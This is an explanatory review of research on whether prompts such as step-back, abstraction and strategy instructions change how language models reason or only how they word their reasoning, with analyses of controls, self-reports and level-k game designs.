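# Testing whether language models reason differently when asked to, and whether they know the limits of their reasoning

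## What separates a different reasoning operation from different wording

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a user gives a model a problem, it may answer at once or write out some working first. Researchers call this working the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The wording of the user's request, or prompt, strongly influences the trace. For example, a model told to reason from general principles will usually write about general principles.

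A prompt can change a model's wording without changing the procedure it uses to reach its answer, and a change in procedure is harder to establish. A separate question is whether the model accurately describes its own reasoning, including which problems it can't solve.

### Reasoning traces and reasoning models

A reasoning trace can help a model reach the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that written reasoning gives a model extra information to use and an opportunity for extra computation.

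Developers have built on this by training reasoning models, which write long traces before answering without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such training process. The company gave its model problems with checkable answers and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to the format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. During training, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

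Training of this sort favours traces that lead to correct answers, but it does not directly favour traces that accurately describe how the model reached them. Developers can also train the wording of a trace. The early model mixed English and Chinese, so at a later stage of the same project DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language. The traces became easier to read, and performance fell slightly.

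Researchers also cannot assume that a model follows an instruction about how to reason. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to show no working under any circumstances. The models still answered at length about a third of the time. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. A researcher who compares two prompts therefore has to check what the model did under each.

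### Abstraction prompts

An abstraction prompt is an instruction to state the general principle, the problem type or a higher-level question before solving. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential version called step-back prompting. In one example, the problem is to find what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The model first answers a "step-back question" about the physical principles involved, which yields the ideal gas law. Under that law, pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume, so it falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its former value. In another example, the problem is to find which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The step-back question is about Leopold's whole education history, which contains the answer and is easier to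 look up.

A self-prompted ladder repeats step-back prompting at increasing levels of abstraction. The model writes its own more abstract question, answers it, and then does the same one level up. For the gas problem, the first question might be which law links pressure, temperature and volume, and the second might be what such laws have in common. The first question has an obvious use in solving the problem, but the second may add nothing except a more philosophical trace.

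Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used a different format, in which each step of the trace states its abstract purpose before giving the details. Their illustrations apply the word "abstraction" both to a different procedure and to the same procedure presented differently. In one, the equation x² + 2x + 1 = 0 is solved by two procedures. The step-by-step solution rewrites the left side as (x + 1)² and reads off x = −1, while the abstract solution substitutes the coefficients into the general quadratic formula. In another illustration, the task is to count the fruits in a list that also contains books and a pencil. Both traces pick out the fruits, note how many there are of each, and add 1 + 5 + 3 + 1, but the abstract trace puts these steps under the headings "identify", "identify the number" and "sum".

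Abstraction prompts often raise scores. In *RLAD* (2025), a project that trained models to write useful abstractions, prompts containing an abstraction beat standard prompts by 18.0% on average across 37 domains outside mathematics. A gain of that size shows that the added text helped, but it could have done so in several ways, for instance by giving the model a fact or method it would otherwise have missed. Stating a principle is also not the same as using it. When Zheng and colleagues sorted the errors that remained on high-school physics questions after step-back prompting, more than 90% had occurred after the model stated the principle.

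### What is computed and how

Researchers usually make this distinction precise with three levels of analysis, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for any system that processes information. Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns how the system reaches a solution, including which representations it uses and what it does with them. The implementation level concerns the physical realisation, which in a language model means its artificial neurons and the weighted connections between them. Marr's own example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds up prices, and the order of the items doesn't affect the sum. At the algorithmic level, one register might work in decimal digits and another in binary.

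A reasoning operation is a procedure, at the algorithmic level, that determines which information a solver uses and how the solver combines it to reach the next step or the answer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) places operations at the same level in its taxonomy of 28 cognitive elements. It lists abstraction, meaning generalising from specific cases, as an operation, and treats the choice of strategy as a separate control that selects which operations to use. This separation is useful here because a prompt might change which operations a model chooses without changing which ones are available to it.

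Suppose, then, that an abstraction prompt has some effect on a model's output. There are three hypotheses about what happened.

- **A new operation.** With the prompt, the model carries out a procedure that it could not have carried out without it. A prompt does not alter the model's parameters, so the procedure has to come from the content of the prompt or from a new combination of things the model could already do.
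- **A selection change.** The model already had the operation but would not have chosen it for this problem.
- **A wording-only change.** The model describes its reasoning differently and the operation stays as it was.

Ariel and colleagues' experiments show a fairly clear selection change. The researchers reworded only the sentence in the prompt that asked for the final answer. Some models wrote long answers much more often under one wording than under another, and in every one of these models, accuracy on mathematics problems rose with the share of long answers. The models could already work the problems out in writing, and the wording of that sentence affected how often they did.

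Showing that an operation is new is much harder, because it requires evidence that the model would not have used it under any other reasonable prompt. A language model's words also feed into its later computation, so a change in wording can lead to a change of operation, unlike when a person tidies up an account after reasoning. Different hypotheses may also hold for different problems under the same prompt.

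### Adding the numbers from 1 to 100

A simple sum shows how one might tell the hypotheses apart. Three solvers each add up a written list of the numbers from 1 to 100 and answer 5,050. The first adds term by term, getting 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The second looks only at the last number, n, and uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 100 × 101/2. The third also adds term by term, but comments on the invariant structure of arithmetic sequences along the way.

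Neither the answer nor the style of the explanation reveals who did what. A change to the list does.

| Solver | Correct list | 37 written as 38 | Final 100 written as 101 | Work for 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term by term, plain description | 5,050 | 5,051 | 5,051 | 999 additions |
| Term by term, lofty description | 5,050 | 5,051 | 5,051 | 999 additions |
| Formula | 5,050 | 5,050 | 5,151 | one addition, one multiplication, one division |

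A misprint in the middle of the list changes both term-by-term answers but not the formula's. A misprint at the end makes the formula's answer wrong by 101 and the other two wrong by 1. If the list is lengthened to 1,000 numbers, adding term by term takes about ten times as much work, while the formula still takes three steps. The solver with the lofty vocabulary behaves exactly like the plain one in every column.

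Telling reasoning operations apart generally requires testing how they respond to changes, because descriptions of them are not enough. The changes need to be chosen carefully. A solver who simply remembers that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 would also ignore the misprint at 37, and would look like a user of the formula. A less familiar list, such as 1 to 873, separates the two, because the formula gives 381,501 and remembering 5,050 doesn't help.

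Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. They call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (Dawson, 2022) discusses three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence. Each has a counterpart in the sum: relative complexity (how the work grows with the length of the list), errors (5,051 or 5,151) and intermediate states (the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10).

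*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, an essay in the philosophy of cognitive science, raises a serious objection to relying on such evidence. It argues that processing times, relative complexity and verbal reports cannot decide between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond systematically to states of the brain. The sum suggests that the objection is partly right. If a solver's answer changes when 37 becomes 38, the solver must have used that number, so we can test from outside which information a solver uses. It is harder to test how the solver combined that information, because someone who applied the formula, compared the list with the correct sequence and added 1 for the misprint would also arrive at 5,051. Researchers studying language models can do something psychologists mostly could not, which is to record and alter the internal states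 of any model whose parameters they hold.

The rule already yields results on real models. A procedure that counts letters one by one should do about equally well on 29 letters and 30. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gave the right answer 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29, probably because "30" is much more common in ordinary text. GPT-4 was not just counting, and a confident step-by-step account of the count would not have changed that.

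A model can also use the vocabulary of reasoning without the internal processing associated with it. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a prompt that told a small open model to use expressions such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculation. An internal signal that the researchers associate with reasoning was weaker under this prompt than when the model simply answered the question, whereas real requests for reasoning strengthened it substantially. The signal does not directly measure success, though, since some prompts raised it further than a step-by-step request did while accuracy stayed about the same.

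### What models report about themselves

Asking the model how it reasoned may not avoid these difficulties. Its answer is a self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own processing, behaviour or ability, and self-reports differ in what would make them true.

A model may report what it did in a single run, such as "I used the formula." The altered list is a reasonable check of this report, although the model may use a different operation on the second run. A model may also report how it tends to behave, such as "For long sums I normally use the formula." Checking this requires giving the model many sums and counting how often it uses the formula. Such a report can be correct without any insight into a particular run, for example because the training text described how similar models behave. Finally, a model may report what it can solve, such as "I can add the numbers from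 1 to 1,000 without writing anything down." We can check this by letting the model try or, if the report is a probability, by comparing many such probabilities with the results.

Accuracy in one of these does not carry over to the others. A model could correctly forecast that it will get the sum right and then misdescribe how it did so. Li and colleagues group knowledge of one's own state, capabilities and chances of solving a task as self-awareness, which suits a study of written reasoning but is too coarse for testing self-reports. A correct report also does not establish that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. Someone who had seen the model's earlier results on long sums might have made the same forecast.

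To test whether the reasoning operation changed, researchers compare task results under different prompts, label reasoning traces step by step, run experiments that alter the written steps, and take measurements inside the model. To test whether models know the limits of their reasoning, researchers compare models' reports about their processing with what can be measured or deliberately changed inside them, and compare models' forecasts of their own success with their later results and with outside observers' forecasts.

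## Experiments that change the reasoning instruction

The most direct experiment gives a model the same problems under two different instructions and compares the scores. It is inexpensive and works on any model, including those whose parameters are secret. To learn why an instruction raised the score, researchers have to rule out other things the new prompt may have added, such as a worked example, an extra fact, more space to work through the problem or a second attempt.

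### Step-back prompting and Abstraction-of-Thought

Zheng and colleagues implemented step-back prompting as two requests. For physics and chemistry, they first asked the model for the concepts and principles involved in the problem, and showed it a sample question with its principles. They then gave the model the problem and the principles together and asked it to solve the problem by following the principles. They compared this with asking the question alone, with adding "Let's think step by step", and with adding "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". They tested Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023.

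| Model and high-school subject | Bare question | "Step by step" | "Deep breath" | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| PaLM 2, chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2, physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama 2, chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

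The "deep breath" prompt is a rough placebo here because it adds an instruction but no principle. It didn't improve PaLM 2's physics score, so an encouraging sentence doesn't explain that model's gain from step-back prompting. But it doesn't control for the extra text or the extra request. For GPT-4, step-back prompting has almost no advantage over "step by step". The 1.6-point difference in physics is two or three of the 151 questions, and the chemistry difference is less than one question. On a set of simple arithmetic word problems, PaLM 2 scored 84.3% with step-back prompting and 84.4% with "step by step". Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles involved, such as addition, were too simple to need recalling. These results fit a selection change, in which the prompt got a weaker model to recall something useful that a stronger model often recalled anyway.

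Step-back prompting had its largest effect on questions about people and dates, where the model could also search for documents. With an ordinary search, PaLM 2 answered 57.4% of them correctly. When it also searched with the more general question it had generated, it answered 68.7% correctly, and its score on the harder half rose from 46.8% to 62.3%. The prompt changed which information the model used, so it changed the reasoning operation. But much of the benefit probably came from the better search query, and a person typing in the same query might have helped just as much.

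Hong and colleagues tested their Abstraction-of-Thought format, in which each step states its purpose before its details, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. They showed each model three worked examples, either in the ordinary step-by-step format or in the abstract one. GPT-4 scored 86.7% with the ordinary examples and 91.6% with the abstract ones, while Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 60.0% and 75.1%. However, the ordinary examples were in words, whereas some of the abstract ones were Python programs, and the researchers ran the programs that the models wrote in reply. GPT-4's gain came entirely from the algorithmic tasks, where its score rose from 86.4% to 97.0%. On the language tasks, it fell from 87.0% to 86.7%. A model that uses a Python interpreter for its calculations is certainly working differently, but this may be due to the code rather than the abstraction.

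The researchers recognised this problem and ran a better-controlled experiment with training instead of prompting. They trained models on the same 10,000 questions with the reasoning written in different ways. Llama 3 8B scored 49.7% after training on abstract traces and 39.7% after training on an existing collection of ordinary ones. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the abstract traces in the ordinary format, keeping the main content and the mixture of words and code. Llama scored 43.0% after training on these, and 46.5% after training on ordinary traces that the same language model had written from scratch, again with some code. Against these two comparisons, the advantage of the abstract format shrank from 10.0 points to between 3.2 and 6.7. For a second model, Mistral 7B, it shrank from 11.7 points to about 4. The abstract format still helped somewhat, but most of the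 original difference for Mistral, and perhaps for Llama, had other causes.

Tests of similar prompts on newer models have found small effects. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read images, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, on visual puzzles. A prompt that framed the puzzle as a more general task raised scores on abstraction puzzles by about 1.3 points over an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and detailed step-by-step instructions raised them by about as much. The benchmark has 200 abstraction puzzles, so this is fewer than three more correct answers per model. On puzzles that involve mentally rotating or folding shapes, every alternative prompt lowered scores slightly.

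*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar test with Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of figures and fills in the missing one. Hints about the patterns had no significant average effect in any of three versions of the test. The study suggests that the models struggle with the abstract reasoning itself rather than with knowing which patterns to consider. The physics errors that remained after step-back prompting support a similar interpretation.

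### Asking for a particular strategy

An instruction to "be more abstract" leaves open what the model should do. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, gave more specific instructions. They used TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house. Each prompt described one of four strategies and listed its steps:

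- Supposition following assumes that something is true, traces the consequences and looks for a contradiction.
- Chain construction derives one implication after another until it reaches the answer.
- The compound strategy combines statements into intermediate conclusions and builds on those.
- Concatenation merges two or more statements into a single conclusion that carries the implications of each.

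The researchers then read 100 TruthQuest answers per prompt and labelled the strategies in them. They did this for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and for R1-Distill, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. They also labelled answers to a prompt that named no strategy.

| Strategy | Phi-4: follows it when asked / unasked | Phi-4 accuracy | R1-Distill: follows it when asked / unasked | R1-Distill accuracy |
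|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99% / 88% | 45.1% | 81% / 64% | 62.7% |
| Chain construction | 61% / 12% | 49.0% | 53% / 11% | 62.5% |
| Compound | 81% / 12% | 47.1% | 78% / 34% | 61.4% |
| Concatenation | 55% / 17% | 47.4% | 32% / 2% | 63.0% |
| None named | – | 47.2% | – | 63.4% |

The prompts clearly changed what the models wrote but barely changed their accuracy. Accuracy also varied little on ZebraLogic, ranging from 25.1% to 27.3% for Phi-4 and from 31.0% to 32.0% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

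Some of the labels may reflect wording more than procedure. The labelling rules treat "suppose" and "assume" as strong signs of supposition following, and "link" and "concatenate" as strong signs of concatenation. The concatenation prompt repeatedly uses the word "concatenation", so a response that merely echoed the prompt would tend to get that label. The rules for chain construction mention no such keywords, so Phi-4's rise from 12% to 61% for that label is probably the best evidence in the study that a prompt changed the written procedure.

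The models did equally well under every prompt, but this doesn't show that they were doing the same thing each time. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three characters. A says that if C is a truth-teller, then B is a liar. B says that A is a truth-teller if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is a truth-teller.

A solver who follows suppositions might start by assuming that A lies. Then C's statement is false, so C lies too. But then the condition in A's "if" statement isn't met, which makes the statement true, and a liar can't make a true statement. So A tells the truth, which means C does too, and B is a liar. A solver who builds a chain can start with C's statement, which implies that A and C are the same type. B claims they are different types, so B is a liar. That makes A's statement true, so A tells the truth, and so does C. The two solvers use different operations and reach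 the same answer.

The same can happen across a whole set of puzzles. Two strategies that each solve 47% of the puzzles might solve the same ones or largely different ones. Finding out requires comparing the answers puzzle by puzzle.

### One correct answer in four attempts

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of puzzles that at least one of the four strategy prompts solved. They called this the "oracle" accuracy, since reaching it would require always knowing which answer to trust. For Phi-4 on TruthQuest, it was 82.9%, compared with 49.0% for the best single prompt. They conclude that a model would do much better if it could choose the right strategy for each puzzle.

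The gain could also come from repeated attempts. The researchers ran the models with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, and four attempts with one prompt could solve more puzzles than one attempt. If Phi-4, with no strategy named, had a 47.2% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would solve 1 − (1 − 0.472)⁴, or about 92%, of the puzzles at least once in four attempts. If it always solved the same 47.2% of the puzzles and always failed on the rest, the share would stay at 47.2%. The actual share for four attempts with one prompt lies somewhere between these two figures, and so does 82.9%. Unless we know that share, we can't attribute any of the gain to the differences between the strategies.

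The researchers ran the no-strategy prompt four times per puzzle, so they could have made the comparison, but their tables give oracle accuracy only for the strategy prompts. Lucky guesses also matter, because a puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers, and four random guesses would include the right one about 41% of the time. ZebraLogic puzzles usually have many more possible answers, and oracle accuracy on them was much closer to the accuracy of a single prompt (37.7% versus 27.3% for Phi-4).

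Similar doubts apply to Zhang and colleagues' methods for combining the four answers. A majority vote raised Phi-4's accuracy on TruthQuest to 54.9%, and breaking ties with the model's own probabilities raised it to 57.3%. For R1-Distill, having a model check the reasoning raised accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 63.4% for the best single prompt. These gains are useful, but they compare four attempts with one. It would be fairer to compare these methods with a vote among four answers to the same prompt.

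Another measurement suggests that the prompts affected more than vocabulary. Phi-4 gave the words of its final TruthQuest answer an average probability of 0.993 when the prompt named no strategy and about 0.96 when it named one. But the second figure was nearly identical for all four strategies, so the drop may reflect something the strategy prompts had in common, such as their longer instructions.

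### Models that ignore the instruction

Reasoning models often ignore instructions about how to write their traces. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired 300 questions with simple instructions that they could check automatically, such as writing only in Chinese, using only capital letters or avoiding commas. They tested six open-weight reasoning models, sometimes applying the instruction to the trace and sometimes to the main response that follows it. On average, the models complied in 57.3% of main responses but only 15.6% of traces.

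Compliance depended heavily on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, but none of the six models ever wrote a trace entirely in capitals when asked to. The average may slightly overstate how well the models follow instructions, because the researchers set the word limits so that a model ignoring them would still meet them 20% of the time. Models complied less often on the harder sets of questions, where a change of reasoning would matter most. Training one model on traces that followed such instructions raised its compliance from 11% to 27%.

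These instructions concern format, language and length, so the results do not measure how often models follow an instruction to use a certain strategy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill followed the requested strategy in 32% to 81% of its answers. But the gap between trace and response is a particular risk for abstraction prompts, because a model might reason as it would have anyway and then write an abstract-sounding explanation in its main response. A researcher who read only the response could miss that the reasoning had not changed.

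Smaller models have trouble with more elaborate instructions as well. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five styles of reasoning on 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. Some styles asked for brief notes or symbols, and others asked the model to explore several paths and backtrack from dead ends. The exploratory styles helped on open-ended number puzzles, but only in larger models. Small models often guessed early or did not follow the style. The brief styles made the output much shorter on structured tasks without reducing accuracy.

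Each model in this study wrote one continuous response per question, with no randomness. This removes chance from the comparison but limits what a reasoning style can do. In one example, the model explores three "branches" of a problem and votes among them. Because all three are in the same response, later branches can draw on earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate attempts.

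Guo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose a reasoning style for each question, which separates choosing a style from using it. When they trained it on examples of the best style for each question, it relied on a few superficial preferences. Rewarding it for correct and efficient answers worked better. So a model can have several styles available and still choose badly among them, though this experiment tested only one model.

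### Prompts that ask for reflection

Researchers can also write a series of prompts that ask for increasing reflection: answer immediately, think step by step, argue against your first answer, and weigh both sides. These prompts differ in more than the amount of reflection they ask for. The later ones also produce more text, and the instruction to argue against the first answer gives the model a reason to change it, whether or not it was right. If accuracy falls with that prompt, the cause may be this pressure rather than the additional reasoning.

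Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether reflection corrects errors. They asked eight models to produce new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each model had to supply four questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying existing test questions. In half of the sessions it had to invent the questions, and in the other half it had to find them elsewhere. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. In a control condition, it simply tried again without any advice.

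The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but the models kept their valid questions and replaced only the failed ones, so the share could not fall. If every replacement had the same 23% chance of being valid as an original question, the share would rise to about 41% without any learning from mistakes. The same calculation gives 31.4% for questions the models had to invent, where they reached 28.1%, and 49.4% for questions they had to find, where they reached 60.2%. The models may therefore have corrected some mistakes when finding questions, which was the easier version of the task.

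The control condition supports this reading. Simply trying again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. The third kind, a full explanation of the error, did somewhat better on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues would expect 74.7% if the type of failure were random but some types remained more common than others. The models therefore repeated their mistakes only 10.7 percentage points more often than expected by chance. In one session, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and stated that the riddle was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. On its second attempt, the model chose the same riddle and gave the same justification. The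 rule against copying appeared in its trace, but the model did not apply it.

Two of the study's other results need caution. Language models judged the questions, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders. Reasoning models and other models both gained about 22 points from reflection, based on the study's own averages for each model, although the researchers report that reasoning models gained less.

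*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares reflection with repeated sampling, in which the model answers the question several times independently. The study gave both methods the same number of tokens, because reflection usually uses more computation than a single answer. One reasoning trace might take 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism might take 1,600. No reflection method beat repeated sampling in any of four settings, and reflection did significantly worse in six comparisons. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and models that small are worse at judging their own work, so larger ones might benefit more from reflection.

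### Giving one model's abstraction to another

When the same model writes an abstraction and solves the problem, it is hard to tell what helped, because the instruction and the trace's style, length and content all change together. The training project *RLAD* separated some of these factors by having one model read the problem and write an abstraction, and another solve the problem using that abstraction.

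Both models learn by trial and error. The more often the solver succeeds with an abstraction, the more reward the writer earns. The solver earns a reward for correct answers only when it has received an abstraction, which discourages it from ignoring abstractions. To give the writer a starting point, the researchers had a stronger model summarise useful lessons from several attempts at each problem.

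In one problem, the task is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The abstraction suggests writing each divisor as a list of the powers of its prime factors. The condition is then easier to handle because it only requires that, for each prime, at least one divisor in the set contain the full power. This gives the solver a method but leaves the counting to be done.

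In the most informative experiment, o4-mini received abstractions from the trained writer, although it had not been trained to use them. Its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 84.8% to 90.0%. The writer was the weaker of the two models, so the gain did not depend on getting reasoning from a stronger solver.

Giving o4-mini abstractions written by another model tests their content better than their style. Writing an abstraction may make a model more careful, but o4-mini didn't write these, so it could benefit only from the text it received. The abstract style of that text was the same for every problem, while the useful method differed from one problem to the next. Other results in the project also suggest that style is not enough. Very short abstractions brought no consistent benefit, and a small model without the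 special training scored 86.4% on one set of competition problems without abstractions and 78.0% with them.

An abstraction might also help by giving the answer away. To check the abstractions used for the initial training, the researchers gave a model the abstraction without the problem, and it never produced the right answer in 16 attempts. During later training, another model screened the abstractions for answers. *AbstRaL* (2025), which trains models on abstract versions of problems, likewise notes that an abstraction must not simply be the solution. These checks catch an answer stated in the text but would miss a decisive intermediate result, because a model couldn't use that result without seeing the problem.

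### Controls for a comparison of prompts

If a model scores higher when its prompt includes an abstraction, the cause might be the added text's length, its abstract style or its content. Comparing the abstraction with four other texts of the same length can show which of these explains the higher score.

| Text added to the problem | If length helped | If abstract style helped | If content helped |
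|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text with nothing useful in it | gain remains | gain disappears | gain disappears |
| Abstract-sounding text with nothing useful in it | gain remains | gain remains | gain disappears |
| A good abstraction of a different problem | gain remains | gain remains | gain disappears |
| The same abstraction in plain words | gain remains | gain disappears | gain remains |

Researchers have used versions of most of these controls, though rarely together. The "deep breath" prompt is a short version of the plain text, and the prompt that asked for "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculation is close to the abstract-sounding one. Hong and colleagues' rewritten traces kept the content and removed the abstract format. *RLAD* used unrelated abstractions only to check that solutions followed the abstraction the solver had received, which they matched more often than an unrelated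 one. It did not measure whether an unrelated abstraction would lower accuracy.

Length can also distort results in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues found that their strategy prompts did badly on ZebraLogic puzzles with more than 16 clues, and they suspect that the models ran out of the tokens allowed for an answer. If so, a strategy that needs more writing would look worse than it is.

Repeated sampling is a separate control, for extra attempts rather than extra text. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses it to compare step-back prompting with simpler prompts, giving each an equal budget and scoring the model's most frequent answer. *RLAD* compares solutions spread over several abstractions with the same number of solutions written without any. At a moderate budget, 71% of competition problems had at least one correct solution with abstractions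 and 65% without. At the largest budget, the figures were 87% and 82%. More attempts alone therefore do not explain the advantage. But the two solvers were trained differently, and the budget did not include the tokens used to write the abstractions.

A small extension of the o4-mini experiment would test directly whether the content of the abstractions matters. Researchers could pair each abstraction with the wrong problem and measure o4-mini's accuracy again. If accuracy fell back to about 80%, the content would be responsible for the gain. If it stayed near 86%, the method in the abstraction would have been irrelevant. A fall well below 80% would show that o4-mini follows abstractions even when they mislead it.

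## Tasks whose answers show which operation was used

Different reasoning operations can produce equal scores, so researchers also use tasks on which different operations lead to different answers, like the misprinted sums from 1 to 100. They have built such tasks for two abilities that matter for abstraction prompts. One is repeating a reasoning step a given number of times, as a self-prompted ladder is meant to do. The other is extracting the structure that several problems share.

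### Counting rounds of strategic thinking

In one game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. A player who doesn't think about the others might pick 50. A player who expects everyone else to pick 50 should pick about 40, a player who expects 40 should pick about 32, and so on. Economists call these players level 0, level 1 and level 2, and call the level a player's strategic depth. In general, a level-k player expects the others to be at level k − 1 and makes the best response, which is the choice that earns the most against them. Researchers have to assume what a level-0 player would choose.

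We can infer a player's depth of reasoning from a choice only if no other depth leads to the same choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, call this condition level-k distinguishability. A game satisfies it up to some maximum depth if each depth from 0 to that maximum leads to a different action.

A simple division game fails the condition because different depths of reasoning lead to the same answer. Suppose two players each claim some of ten coins and get what they claimed only if the claims add up to ten or less. If a level-0 player claims three, the best response is to claim seven, and the best response to seven is to claim three. Whatever the first claim was, depth 2 gives the same claim as depth 0, and depth 3 the same as depth 1, so someone who claims three coins may have thought two rounds ahead or not at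 all.

Another problem with familiar games is that a language model's training text probably contains their solutions. Zhang and Sarkar cite two other studies from 2026 that suggest this matters. In one, models did much worse when random payoffs replaced those of well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the standard strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer the best.

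### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed a new game. Five players sit in a ring and simultaneously choose a whole number each from 1 to 20. A player earns the number chosen in points, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the neighbours and picks 20.

A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to choose the same number, c. There are three choices worth comparing:

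- c − 3 earns the large bonus, for a total of c + 7.
- c + 7 earns the small bonus, for a total of c + 10, but is only possible if c is 13 or less.
- 20 earns 20 points without any bonus.

If c is 14 or more, adding 7 would give a number above 20, which isn't allowed, and subtracting 3 earns at least 21, so subtracting 3 is the best response. If c is 11, 12 or 13, adding 7 is possible and earns between 21 and 23, more than either alternative, so it is the best response. Starting from 20, this rule produces the whole sequence.

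| Depth | Expects neighbours to choose | Best response | Points earned if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |

All ten numbers are different. At depth 10 the best response is 20 again, so the game can identify depths from 0 to 9.

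The upward jumps at depths 4 and 7 make one shortcut detectable. A solver might work out the first few steps, notice that the number falls by 3 each time and keep subtracting. This gives 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 5, 2, which is wrong from depth 4 onwards, and 8, 5 and 2 are not correct answers at any depth. A subtler shortcut exists because the sequence moves three places backwards around a circle of ten numbers, but a solver can't discover that from the first two or three values.

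The study also used adapted versions of three existing games. In a modified money-request game, players ask for 50 to 70 points and earn a bonus for asking for slightly less than the opponent. In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins the prize. In a Nash demand game, two players claim parts of a prize of 20, and if their combined claims are too large, the player who claimed less still receives 80% of their claim. All three games satisfy the condition up to depth 10. However, their sequences move by a constant amount (70, 68, 66 and so on in the first), apart from the last step in the Nash demand game, so only the ring game can separate repeated reasoning from extrapolation.

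### Right steps, wrong number of steps

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model played each game 20 times against opponents at each level from 0 to 9, so the correct depth ranged from 1 to 10. In the first condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. The table gives the share of trials in which the model's action had exactly the right depth, then the share in which it was at most one level off. The ring game's figures exclude depth 10, where the right answer is the same as at depth 0.

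| Model | Modified money-request | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% (99.0%) | 54.0% (100%) | 49.0% (91.0%) | 41.1% (97.8%) |
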